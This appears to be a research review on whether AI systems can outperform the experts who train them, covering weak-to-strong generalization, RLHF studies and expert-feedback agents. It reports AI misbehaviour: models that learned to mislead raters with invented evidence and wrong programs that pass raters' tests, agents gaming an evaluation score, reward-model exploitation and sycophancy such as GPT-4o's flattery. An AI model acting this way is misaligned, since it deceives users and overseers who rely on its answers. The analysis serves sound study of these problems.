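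More feedback can make the student worse. Burns and colleagues expect that a student trained by plain fine-tuning on unlimited labels would copy its teacher perfectly and so do no better than it. In reward modelling, students much larger than their teachers often improved at first, then declined before completing one full pass through the training data. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) cites large experiments by Busbridge and colleagues in which adding teacher-labelled examples eventually eliminated the gain, even when the student was far more capable than the teacher.

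### The mathematics of disagreement

*Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur, 2024) gives conditions under which the student must outperform its teacher. The theory covers tasks whose answer is a number, such as the right dose of a drug.

Suppose the right dose rises in a straight line with a patient's weight, and the student can learn only straight-line rules. The teacher's doses follow the true line on the whole, but are too high at some weights and too low at others. The student learns the straight line closest to the teacher's doses, which can't reproduce these ups and downs. If the teacher's doses instead lie on a straight line that is too steep, the student copies that line exactly and does no better than the teacher.

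The difference between the student's answers and the teacher's, averaged over cases after squaring, is called the misfit. With errors measured in the same way, the theorem is

student's error ≤ teacher's error − misfit.

If the teacher's error is 10 and the misfit is 4, the student's error is at most 6. The student improves on the wobbling teacher because there is a misfit, but not on the teacher whose line is too steep, because there is no misfit.

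The proof is a piece of geometry. Picture every possible rule as a point, with the squared distance between two points equal to the average squared difference between their answers. The rules that the student can learn form a convex set, which means that any blend of two of them is also in the set. Training takes the student to the point in this set nearest to the teacher. Suppose the true rule is in the set as well, and draw lines from the student's point to the teacher and to the truth. The angle between them must be at least 90 degrees, because otherwise a small step towards the truth would also bring the student closer to the teacher, and the student is already as close as it can get. For a right angle, Pythagoras' theorem gives

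(teacher to truth)² = (teacher to student)² + (student to truth)².

A wider angle only makes the left side larger. The three squared distances are the teacher's error, the misfit and the student's error, so the theorem follows.

Charikar and colleagues tested the result on artificial data, and the gain almost exactly equaled the misfit. The pattern also held when they trained a pretrained model on labels from much smaller models to predict properties of real molecules, such as solubility. The theorem suggests choosing among several such students by picking the one for which the teacher's error minus the misfit is smallest. On one of the molecular datasets, the student chosen this way had the lowest true error.

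However, the theorem applies only if the student can represent the true rule, at least approximately. When the researchers had the better-prepared network teach the worse-prepared one instead, the misfit measured how much accuracy the student lost. With very little pretraining data, the smaller network was the better-prepared one because it had learned more useful features. So if a doctor and her assistant disagree about an X-ray, she can't tell from the disagreement alone which of them is right.

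The original theorem covers only squared error, but most of the tasks Burns and colleagues used involve choosing between categories. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the theorem to classification. The more realistic version of the result doesn't require the student's possible rules to form a convex set. Its bound has an additional error term, which shrinks as the student combines more models.

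### Later replications and limits

Researchers have since found the effect in multi-step tasks. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories* (2025), a strong model learned from records of a weaker model acting in interactive environments, including its failed attempts. The strong model consistently did better than the weak one and, by the paper's own measure, recovered up to 39.4 per cent of what training on expert records would have given.

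Other results suggest that the teacher's errors still matter. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) proves that when the student's starting knowledge and the teacher are both biased, training briefly on the teacher's labels does not bring the student to the right answer even with unlimited data, because a mixture of two biased sources is generally still biased. The student could still overtake the teacher, but it may stop well short of what it could do.

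Another kind of limited teacher can handle only easy cases. Burns and colleagues fine-tuned models on easy chess puzzles with correct solutions. The models got better at somewhat harder puzzles, but on the hardest ones they did no better than without the training, and sometimes slightly worse. Results were better on language questions, where large models trained on easy examples often did well on the full range of difficulty. The doctor may be in a similar position if she can confidently label only routine X-rays.

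One remedy is to discard labels that are probably wrong. Burns and colleagues tried keeping only the labels the teacher was most confident about, but this stopped helping once the labels were 70 to 80 per cent accurate. *Trust Functions* (2026) instead trains a second network to predict whether each label is correct, using the teacher model's internal activity. The student learns only from labels that pass, and can then serve as the teacher for another round. The paper reports gains that build up from round to round and calls the result "near-lossless" in its title. But the second network presumably has to be trained on some questions with known answers, and the expert may be unable to supply those.

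The same doubt applies to a result in Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*. Two researchers spent seven days refining four earlier methods on a pair of small Qwen models and recovered 23 per cent of the gap. AI agents running on Claude then worked for five more days, at a cost of about $18,000, and recovered 97 per cent. According to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, there were nine agents, each with access to a server that evaluated its attempts. Calculating the share of the gap recovered requires correct answers, so the search for a method used more than the weak teacher's labels. Anthropic found that the agents gamed the score in ways it had not anticipated, and The Decoder reports that the gains vanished in production. Recovering 97 per cent of the gap on one dataset is therefore poor evidence that a weak teacher is enough in general.

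### Whether feedback only drew out an existing skill

A defender of the ceiling claim can reply that the strong students already had the skill, and that the weak labels only showed them which task to do. Burns and colleagues largely agree, saying that the weak teacher only needs to elicit what the strong model already knows. On seven of their language tasks, they compared full fine-tuning on correct labels with putting five correctly answered examples in the prompt. For the largest models, the two methods often worked about equally well, and five examples are hardly enough to teach a skill from scratch.

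Some of the theory is weaker support than it looks. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) explains the effect as elicitation, where training draws out the student's latent knowledge, but it assumes that pretraining already covered what the task requires. It therefore shows how elicitation could work, but not how often it is the right explanation.

In other accounts, the teacher contributes something as well. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), which studies 12 pairs of openly available models, asks how a student that is right 60 per cent of the time could learn from a teacher that is right 70 per cent of the time and end up at 75. It explores the explanation that teacher and student have complementary knowledge, so each can be right where the other is wrong. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) presents a mathematical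 model of this. The student has learned a hard skill in pretraining that is useful for many tasks, while the teacher has only an easier skill specific to one task. The student learns the easier skill from the teacher's labels and, if training stops before it forgets the hard one, ends up better than both the teacher and its earlier self.

The objection fails for the chess models because they learned chess entirely from players below the cap, so they had no better play from earlier training to draw out. GPT-2 also could not have known the facts of a world that Abreu and colleagues had made up. A defender might instead say that a model cannot exceed what its teachers collectively know, which fits the evidence from voting fairly well. But this limit is much higher than the one in the original claim, because a large group may know far more than its best member, and even more follows from combining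 what its members know.

Even where the objection is right and the students already had the skill, they did better than their teachers, so the conclusion of the ceiling claim is still false. In those cases the claim's first premise fails, because feedback was not the students' only source of ability.

The objection still supports a narrower claim, that an expert's feedback cannot supply knowledge that is neither in the feedback itself nor in what the AI learned elsewhere. This is close to a truism, but it helps predict how far an assistant can improve. If the doctor's feedback mostly draws out knowledge the assistant already has, improvement will level off once it has drawn that out, and more feedback of the same kind will not restart it. Burns and colleagues raise a related worry about their own experiments. People have written about most of the tasks they used, so the models had probably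 seen human-level answers during pretraining. Knowledge that no human has would not appear in the pretraining data in this way, and might be harder to draw out. The researchers' photograph experiment partly answers this worry, because the students had never seen a labelled image before and still recovered about half the gap, but people find that task easy.

Feedback can also leave a model performing below its existing ability. On the chess puzzles, some students with much weaker teachers solved fewer puzzles than models of the same size that had received no fine-tuning. Such a student can still outscore its teacher, so researchers who compared only those two would count the training as a success.

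## Human raters who approve convincing wrong answers

When an AI stops improving at its expert's level, the expert's ratings level off, and a developer can see that more feedback isn't helping. It is harder to notice when an AI learns to give convincing wrong answers, because the ratings keep rising. Suppose a doctor approves 60 of an AI's 100 X-ray reports before training and 75 afterwards, while biopsies and follow-up scans confirm 50 both times. Her approvals have risen by a quarter, but the reports are no more accurate. If she now relies on the AI more, her patients may be worse off than if the training had changed nothing.

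*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) looked for this failure with real people as raters. Its models were small by today's standards, with about 7 billion parameters each.

In one task, the model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a Python program to solve an algorithmic problem. Both tasks had an independent standard of correctness. Three to five people without a time limit had determined the right answer to each question, and a program was correct only if it passed every test for its problem, with an average of 34 tests per problem.

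The raters were reasonably skilled. For the reading task, Wen and colleagues hired 35 native English speakers through the freelance site Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. For the programming task, they hired 10 computing and electronics students who knew Python. The researchers had already dismissed other recruits for cheating, carelessness or agreeing blindly with the model. Readers had three minutes per question and could see the passage. Programmers had ten minutes and could run their own tests. Raters earned more for correct judgements, and they didn't know whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

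These raters tested the models but did not train them. On the reading task, the training signal came from one of two reward models, one trained on people's earlier judgements of similar arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena. On the programming task, there were too few human judgements to train a reward model, so the model was rewarded when its program passed the two simplest tests. This was a fair imitation of how people check programs, since participants in a pilot study wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

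| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval, percentage points | Raters' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

True accuracy barely improved in any of the three. In the first row, the raters ended up less accurate than a coin toss. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so it measures how convincing the errors were, not how many there were.

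The programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them, so laziness does not explain the result. The error rate rose for 71 to 90 per cent of the raters, depending on the set-up, so the result was not due to a few gullible people either.

### How the models won approval

Before training, the reading model often defended its wrong answers badly. It might switch from arguing for one answer to arguing for the other, or invent a quotation that had nothing to do with the question. After training, it still invented evidence, but the evidence now supported its answer. In one case it made up statistics, and the rater gave them as the reason for agreeing. It also picked out real passages that seemed to support the wrong answer, and its reasoning errors became subtler.

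The programming model learned to write wrong programs that passed the raters' own tests, although it had never seen those tests. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the rater wrote but only 26.8 per cent of the full set of tests. The untrained model's program passed 58.3 per cent of the full set but failed the rater's first test. The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, and they contained fewer of the mistakes that programmers look for first. Raters who couldn't follow the code relied on testing, the check these programs were most likely to pass.

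None of this requires an intention to deceive. Training favoured whatever earned the reward, and convincing errors earned it.

### An audit of the experiment

The reading result is weaker than it looks. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll set out to build on the experiment and found problems in its code, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*. During training, the code cut each story to a few hundred tokens (a token is a word or part of one), although the full passages averaged about 5,000. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86 to 88 per cent of the shortened stories lacked enough information to answer the question. The reward models were not given the story at all. So the AI usually couldn't find the right answer, and the reward model couldn't have recognised it, which left the AI able to learn little except how to sound right.

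Chandna and colleagues then repaired one of the two reading set-ups, the one based on Chatbot Arena votes. They gave both models the full story, replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, and had the AI reason before answering. The AI's accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent. When they removed the story but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the gain came from the story. With the story, answering correctly was apparently the easiest way to get a high score from the reward model.

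The auditors did not repeat the human part of the study, so it is unknown whether people would accept more of the repaired model's remaining errors. They also did not run a corrected version of the programming task, where the flaws were milder. In that task, about 30 per cent of the problem descriptions were too long for the limit, and a cap on program length may have encouraged dense code. In a longer version of the audit, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, they write that they would be somewhat surprised if these flaws explained most of the effect on programs.

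Wen and colleagues reply that many companies also shorten their training texts, and that hiding the story from the reward models imitates a rater with no time to check a long document. The second point has some force, since a doctor who rates reports without opening the X-ray is in much the same position. But the raters in the study did have the story, so the reward models had less information than the people they stood in for.

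The experiment therefore shows that RLHF can produce persuasive errors when the reward contains little information about the truth, but it is poor evidence of how often ordinary training does so. Chandna and colleagues do not dispute that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. They dispute that this study shows how much that incentive affects models' behavior.

A later study, *Machine Bullshit* (2025), found that RLHF raised the share of answers with the top rating to over 80 per cent. On a test set called Marketplace, RLHF also increased empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with true statements).

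### When the reward model's score parts from the rater's

RLHF can reward a bad answer in two ways. The rater may approve it, as Wen and colleagues' raters did, or the reward model may give a high score to an answer the rater would reject. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the second problem in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using models from the GPT-3 series.

Human labels would have cost too much, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models on the labels. They then optimised a language model against one of the smaller models, using either reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the smaller model picks the one with the highest score.

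The horizontal axis of their graphs shows how far optimisation has moved the language model from its starting point. They measured this by the Kullback–Leibler divergence D, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, and worked with its square root, d = √D. The vertical axis shows the score, which is 0 for the starting model. As d grows, the small reward model's score keeps climbing. The stand-in rater's score climbs at first, reaches a peak and then falls. Two formulas fit the stand-in rater's score R well:

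best-of-n: R(d) = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d × (α − β × log d)

Here α sets the early gain, and β sets how quickly the small model's errors reduce it. Under best-of-n, the score peaks at d = α / 2β and returns to its starting value at d = α / β.

With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.25, R peaks at 1, when d = 2. For best-of-n, D = log n − (n − 1)/n, so d = 2 means choosing from about 150 answers. With a million answers the gain falls to about 0.38, and with about 24 million it is zero. On these numbers, the AI that searched a million drafts for one the doctor would overrate would have done better to stop much earlier.

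Larger reward models have a smaller β, so the peak comes later and is higher. Under reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could use the same α for every size, so the benefit of a larger reward model came entirely from its smaller β. They chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

Other changes had less regular effects on the peak. More labels helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance, and the researchers found no simple rule for the effect of more data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) still notes the lack of one. A larger language model gained less from optimisation than a smaller one but did not exploit the reward model more, though the researchers compared only two sizes. A penalty for moving away from the starting model had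 the same effect as stopping early and did not raise the peak.

Collecting new labels during training should help more. If developers split the optimisation into k rounds and train a new reward model on new labels before each round, the formula predicts an extra gain of β × d × log k under reinforcement learning, assuming α and β stay the same across rounds.

But fresh labels work only because the rater doesn't share the reward model's errors. Gao and colleagues note that their set-up leaves out cases where people choose an answer that merely appears to match what they want. If the doctor looked again at an AI that had exploited her reward model, she would see that its reports had got worse. But she would approve even more of an AI that had learned to exploit her own blind spots.

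*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for the reinforcement learning curve also fits methods that train a language model directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. This study also used an AI in place of human judges, with GPT-4's verdicts standing in for true quality.

### Agreement as a way to win approval

An AI can often win approval by agreeing with the person it is talking to. Researchers call this sycophancy when it makes the AI's answers less truthful. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) reports sycophancy in all five assistants tested, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. When a user doubted an answer and asked whether the assistant was sure, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98 per cent of questions. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong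 answer, accuracy fell by up to 27 per cent. The assistants also praised an argument more if the user claimed to like it.

To see whether human feedback encourages this, the researchers used GPT-4 to describe 15,000 pairs of answers by 23 features, such as truthfulness and agreement with the user's beliefs, and then tested which features predicted people's choices. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors. But people also favoured truthful answers, and no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points.

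Training a model to satisfy such preferences had mixed effects on sycophancy. Some kinds increased while Anthropic trained Claude 2 with reinforcement learning. Two kinds declined when the researchers instead used Claude 2's reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers. Claude 2 was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so raters' preferences can't be the only cause.

The most useful experiment for judging the harm involved 266 common misconceptions. An AI instructed to be sycophantic wrote 4,096 replies to each, and a judge picked one. On the hardest misconceptions, Claude 2's reward model still picked a sycophantic reply about 75 per cent of the time, compared with about 25 per cent for a perfect judge that always preferred the truth. So truthful replies were often available, but the reward model did not pick them.

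This study shows that feedback rewards agreement as well as truth, and sometimes rewards agreement more. Later papers sometimes cite it as evidence that human feedback limits what a model can do, which it doesn't show. In one test, users attributed famous poems to the wrong poet, and the assistants often repeated the error. The researchers had used only poems that the assistants could attribute correctly when asked, so the assistants had the knowledge but didn't use it. The researchers did not compare the assistants' skill with their raters' or look for a point at which improvement stopped.

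Sycophancy can still hold an assistant to its user's level in practice. If an AI adopts the doctor's diagnosis whenever she objects to its own, its final answers on the cases they dispute will be right exactly as often as hers, even if its first diagnoses were more accurate.

All five of those assistants are now old, but newer models still show the behaviour. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 versions of openly available models, saved at different stages of training. Models that had only been pretrained rarely dropped an answer because a user objected, but every version with further training did so to some extent. When the user also suggested a different answer, most of these further-trained versions gave up answers they were confident in as often as ones they were unsure of. Further training includes imitating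 written examples as well as learning from preferences, so raters' choices are only one possible cause of the behaviour.

This seems to matter in medicine. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues in which models complied with illogical medical requests up to 100 per cent of the time. But sycophancy is hard to measure well. In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) found five ways of defining it for tests, and they object that researchers don't ask how people perceive the behaviour. When an assistant changes its answer after an objection, it may be flattering the user or responding reasonably to the chance that the user knows something relevant.

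### The GPT-4o update

The clearest case outside the laboratory is an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

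OpenAI had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. Its earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, gives a simpler explanation, that OpenAI focused too much on short-term feedback.

OpenAI's standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, but none of the tests that decided the launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive response from users. It later called this the wrong decision and promised that such doubts could block a launch even when the numbers looked good.

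This is good evidence that approval can mislead a developer with plenty of data, but weaker evidence about experts' feedback. The ratings came from ordinary users reacting to conversations about their own lives, and OpenAI published no figures on whether the answers had become less accurate. Chandna and colleagues also distinguish user feedback from expert feedback, and accept that user feedback has already produced misleading behaviour in real products.

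### Better raters, more time and checks on outcomes

Better raters might have caught more of the wrong answers. Wen and colleagues screened their raters and paid them for accuracy, but did not vary the raters' skill, so their study can't show how much real experts would have helped. The choice of raters seems to matter. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed the most inconsistent raters from existing data, and the majority verdict on whether an answer was harmful flipped for 18.6 per cent of prompts. The new verdicts were not necessarily better, since a rater can be consistently wrong, like the doctor with the outdated rule.

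Developers also have to give better judges more weight than ordinary users. Experienced testers at OpenAI sensed a problem, but the company followed the users' judgment instead.

More time might also help. The readers used their full three minutes on both models' answers, so the limit probably held them back. But Wen and colleagues did not test a longer limit, and unlimited time was not enough in the summary-checking study by Saunders and colleagues. How raters spend their time may matter more. Xing argues that a developer can't make up for inattention by choosing cleverer pairs to compare, because what counts is how closely the rater examines the differences that matter. Critiques written by another AI might direct the rater's attention to those differences.

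Wen and colleagues found more direct evidence for checking outcomes when they also trained their models on true correctness, rewarding only right choices and programs that passed every test. Accuracy rose, and raters' acceptance of wrong answers increased far less than in the main experiment. On the reading task, the models' explanations were unconvincing because training had not rewarded the explanations, and raters more often said they were unsure. On the programming task, raters became more confident, and their confidence was better justified.

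An automatic check on outcomes can still reward misleading work if it covers too little. The reward in the main programming experiment was a check of this kind, but it used two easy tests instead of about 34, and training on it produced the programs that fooled people. Biopsies alone would be a similarly incomplete check on X-ray reports.

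## Agents corrected by an expert over many rounds

A hospital that used an AI to draft X-ray reports would probably keep training it. The doctor would correct its drafts, the developers would retrain it on her corrections, and a few months later they would do the same again. Suppose its accuracy rose for three rounds and then stopped. A defender of the ceiling claim would say that the AI had reached the doctor's level. But improvement can stop for at least four reasons, which are easy to confuse:

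- The expert's knowledge: the AI has learned everything the doctor can teach it, perhaps including her outdated rule.
- The feedback channel: the doctor knows more than her corrections convey, or the AI never asks her about the cases it gets wrong.
- The learner's capacity: her corrections contain what the AI needs, but the model can't make use of them.
- The test's own maximum: the AI is close to full marks, or the answer key contains mistakes that a good report would not match.

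If the AI stops improving, that supports the ceiling claim only if the cause is a limit in the doctor's knowledge. To find the cause, developers can change one thing at a time, such as bringing in a better-informed doctor, asking the same doctor for a different kind of feedback, training a stronger model, or using a harder test. If the AI starts improving again after one of these changes, that change probably removed the limit. Developers also need to know the doctor's own score, because an AI can stop improving well below or well above it.

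### An AI that decides when to ask

Yang and colleagues built HILA to overcome the limit they expect AI systems to reach without people. In its standard form, three copies of a small language model, usually a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, work on the same problem for three rounds. In each round, every copy is given the problem, its own latest answer and the other copies' answers. It then chooses whether to endorse another copy's answer, create a new one, or defer to the expert and adopt the expert's solution.

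During training, the three actions earn these rewards:

endorse: R

create: R − c

defer: R − d

R is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The penalty for creating a new answer, c, is small, and the penalty for deferring to the expert, d, is larger. Suppose c is 0.1 and d is 0.3, and only the expert can solve the problem. Endorsing then earns 0, creating earns −0.1 and deferring earns 0.7. Training compares each reward with the average of the three, which is 0.2. Deferring is 0.5 above average, so the model becomes more likely to defer in similar situations. If all three actions would lead to the right answer, they earn 1, 0.9 and 0.7. Deferring is then below average, so the model becomes less likely to defer.

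If the expert is also wrong, deferring earns −0.3, the worst result. The training grades answers against an answer key, so it uses information that the expert did not supply, contrary to the first premise of the ceiling claim.

This reward mainly teaches the model when to ask the expert, and a second training loop is meant to teach it what the expert knows. Whenever a copy defers, HILA stores the problem with the expert's worked solution, which the model later learns to reproduce. Yang and colleagues collected about 2,000 such demonstrations.

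In the main experiments with Llama, which used GPT-4o-mini as the expert, training on the reward alone changed accuracy little. It rose from 68.3 to 70.5 per cent on MMLU (multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects) and fell from 33.3 to 32.5 per cent on AMC (problems from mathematics competitions). With the second loop added, accuracy reached 73.6 per cent on MMLU and 35.8 per cent on AMC. Over the whole of training, the share of decisions in which the model deferred fell from 19 to 5 per cent on MMLU and from 24 to 12 per cent on AMC.

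The model asked for help less often and still got more right, so it had probably learned something. To check this, Yang and colleagues tested the trained Llama without the expert or other copies of itself. Its accuracy had risen from 72.8 to 82.1 per cent on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, but only from 8.0 to 10.8 per cent on AMC. GPT-4o-mini, its teacher, solved 39.2 per cent of the AMC problems. The untrained Llama's AMC score varies between experiments, from 8 to 17 per cent, but the trained Llama still scored far below GPT-4o-mini.

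### Whether HILA overtook its experts

Yang and colleagues also tried HILA with stronger and weaker experts, including twenty PhD students in subjects from computer science to economics. The students wrote their solutions in advance, and HILA looked one up whenever it deferred to them, so it could not ask a follow-up question. The table gives the percentage accuracy of each expert alone, then of HILA with that expert on call. Llama alone scored 58.7% on GSM8K, 16.7% on AMC and 57.3% on MMLU.

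| Expert | GSM8K: expert, HILA | AMC: expert, HILA | MMLU: expert, HILA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 66.0, 61.7 | 17.5, 20.8 | 58.0, 59.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 85.7, 74.3 | 39.2, 29.2 | 86.7, 64.3 |
| GPT-4o | 88.3, 77.3 | 46.7, 33.3 | 87.3, 67.3 |
| PhD students (pooled) | 95.0, 78.7 | 97.5, 61.7 | 88.0, 75.3 |

HILA outscored only one of its experts, GPT-3.5-Turbo, and only on AMC and MMLU. The spacing of the percentages suggests that the AMC scores are based on 120 answers and the MMLU scores on 300, so HILA led by about four answers on AMC and five on MMLU. These leads count as synergy because HILA beat both Llama and the expert, but GPT-3.5-Turbo was hardly better than Llama on these two tests. With any of the other experts, a user would have done better to ask the expert every time instead of using HILA.

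This seems to contradict the main results, in which the trained system scored 89.9 per cent on GSM8K and GPT-4o-mini scored 85.7. But the table uses a selection of GSM8K questions that deliberately includes many on which the copies disagreed or the majority was wrong. HILA with GPT-4o-mini scored 74.3 per cent on that selection.

The number of discussion rounds also matters. In a separate experiment on AMC, accuracy rose from 18.3 per cent with one round to 40.8 with four, then fell to 35.0 with five. Yang and colleagues suggest that longer discussions can spread errors among the copies. Assuming that GPT-4o-mini was again the expert, the four-round score beat the expert's 39.2, but only by about two answers.

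The results with people are the most useful for finding the cause of the limit. Replacing GPT-4o with PhD students as the expert raised HILA's AMC score from 33.3 to 61.7 per cent, so the expert's knowledge mattered. But HILA still scored 36 points below the students. One possible reason is that it got their help only when it asked. If the copies agreed on a wrong answer, they might not defer. Developers can make this worse by setting d, the penalty for asking, too high. Raising it from 0.1 to 0.5 made HILA ask less and could reduce its accuracy.

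Yang and colleagues then gave the copies the students' full worked solutions, including the final answers, before the discussion began, so that HILA did not have to ask for them. GPT-4o remained available for later questions. HILA now scored 90.7 per cent on GSM8K and 86.7 on MMLU, close to the students' own scores, but only 65.8 on AMC, where the students had scored 97.5. The most likely explanation for the AMC gap is that the small model could not reliably follow a correct solution to a hard problem, or abandoned it during the discussion. Neither the experts' knowledge nor HILA's reluctance to ask can explain most of that gap.

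### How soon the gains run out

*SynAct* (Liu, Li and Klinkner, 2026) followed agents through ten rounds of correction by an expert, whereas HILA's experiments only compared stages of training. The expert was Claude Opus 4.6, standing in for a person, and the agents ran on four smaller models. The tasks were querying databases, crafting items in a text game, writing shell commands and handling retail customers.

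In each round, an agent attempts every training task eight times. SynAct then looks for situations in which the agent acted differently on different attempts, and calculates how much information the action gives about how the attempt ended. If the agent took one action in four attempts that all ended one way, and another action in four that all ended another way, the score is 1 bit. If all eight ended the same way, the score is 0, even if the actions differed. The method can therefore find important decisions even when every attempt fails, as long as the failures differ.

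Claude reads the highest-scoring decisions, writes a rule of two to four lines, and describes the mistake the rule should prevent. One rule was to check that the agent had all the ingredients before trying to craft anything. The agent's model stays the same, and only the rule changes from round to round.

With Qwen3-32B as the agent, the success rate in the crafting game rose from 46.6 per cent to 58.0 per cent in the first round and 67.2 per cent by the sixth. Its success rate in writing shell commands rose from 32.1 to 47.5 per cent in the first round, but gained less than one percentage point after that. Liu and colleagues explain that a single rule is enough when one mistake dominates, but correcting several different mistakes takes several rounds.

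This is plausible, but the individual curves are too noisy to confirm it. Even without any rule, the agents' accuracy moved by 3.4 to 8.5 points between rounds, and Qwen's crafting score dropped to 58.6 in the eighth round before returning to 67.2 in the tenth. The average over all 16 combinations of model and task is less noisy. It was 28.9 per cent before any feedback, 37.2 after one round and 37.4 after ten, and it never went above 38.1 in between. Almost all of the average gain therefore came from Claude's first rule. SynAct's developers highlight a larger gain of 11.7 points, but they use the best of the ten rounds for each combination, and some of those rounds will have been best by luck.

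The test also doesn't measure any harm the rules do. An agent first attempts each task without the rule. It tries again with the rule only if the benchmark marks the first attempt as a failure and the agent's model detects the described mistake in that attempt. Success on either attempt counts, so a bad rule can't turn a success into a failure. When the researchers instead applied a rule to every database task, it turned 32 to 36 successes into failures. In real use, there may be no benchmark to identify failed first attempts.

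*SkillForge* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) used feedback from people, whereas SynAct's expert was a model. The feedback came from 1,883 past support tickets from a cloud computing provider, each of which included a human engineer's replies. The agent follows a "skill", a written guide with instructions and reference material. In each of three rounds, a language model compares the agent's replies with the engineers' and flags the ones that don't match. Other model-driven steps then look for what the failures have in common and rewrite the guide. The engineers never correct the agent directly.

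Agreement with the engineers improved in every round, whether the first guide came from human experts, past tickets or a general-purpose AI tool. When it came from the experts, agreement rose by 4.09, 5.55 and then 1.35 percentage points, which Liu and colleagues interpret as convergence towards a ceiling. When it came from the general-purpose tool, agreement rose by 7.70, 0.70 and then 3.20 points. Gains this uneven over three rounds do not establish that progress was nearing a limit.

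The types of failure are better evidence. Failures in tone and in the use of diagnostic tools kept declining, but failures of knowledge stopped declining after the first round. SkillForge's developers give three reasons:

- Different engineers gave different or even contradictory replies to similar tickets.
- The developers did not let the system fill the guide with facts about individual cases.
- Engineers often left out the reasoning and experience behind their replies, especially for rare problems.

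Only the contradictory replies might reflect gaps in what the engineers knew. The other two problems are limits of the feedback channel, since the restriction on facts was a design choice and the engineers knew their reasoning but did not write it down. A doctor also leaves her reasoning unstated if she changes "lungs clear" to "small shadow" in a report without saying what made her look there.

The contradictory replies also limit how high an agent can score. Suppose four out of five engineers tell customers with a certain fault to restart the server, and the fifth tells them not to. An agent that always gives the same advice can match at most 80 per cent of the replies. If the fifth engineer is right, an agent that always gives the correct advice may match only 20 per cent.

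After three rounds, the expert-written guide had improved by about 11 points. Liu and colleagues conclude that automatic revision can surpass manually compiled expert knowledge. This holds for the written guide, which evidently left out much of what the engineers' replies contained. It does not show that the agent solved customers' problems better than the engineers did, because the judge uses the engineers' work as the standard, even though it accepts a different solution if it fits the ticket's final resolution. The revisions also needed the engineers' replies, since skills that models wrote for themselves gave no benefit on a benchmark that the SkillForge paper cites.

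### Better-informed experts

In *Beyond Corrected Actions*, Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) varied what the expert knew and how it gave feedback. The tasks were shopping on a simulated website and serving the customers of an airline and an online shop. The expert, a model called Gemma 4 31B, reviewed every step of the students' attempts. Whenever a step was wrong, it wrote a critique and a corrected step. The students then trained on their own mistakes, each followed by the expert's critique and correction, and were tested without the expert.

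The table gives success rates in per cent before training, after one round and after a second round on new attempts. In the last row, the expert model trained on critiques of its own attempts.

| Student | Shopping | Customer service |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E2B | 43.1, 65.3, 72.1 | 24.5, 46.6, 48.2 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 42.1, 62.6, 64.9 | 42.4, 52.1, 55.2 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 4B | 24.3, 58.9, 69.8 | 47.8, 60.3, 58.8 |
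| Gemma 4 31B | 53.1, 61.0, 62.1 | 65.1, 69.4, 65.4 |

Without help, the expert succeeded at 53.1 per cent of the shopping tasks and 65.1 per cent of the customer service tasks. All three smaller students surpassed it at shopping after one round, but none had surpassed it at customer service even after two.

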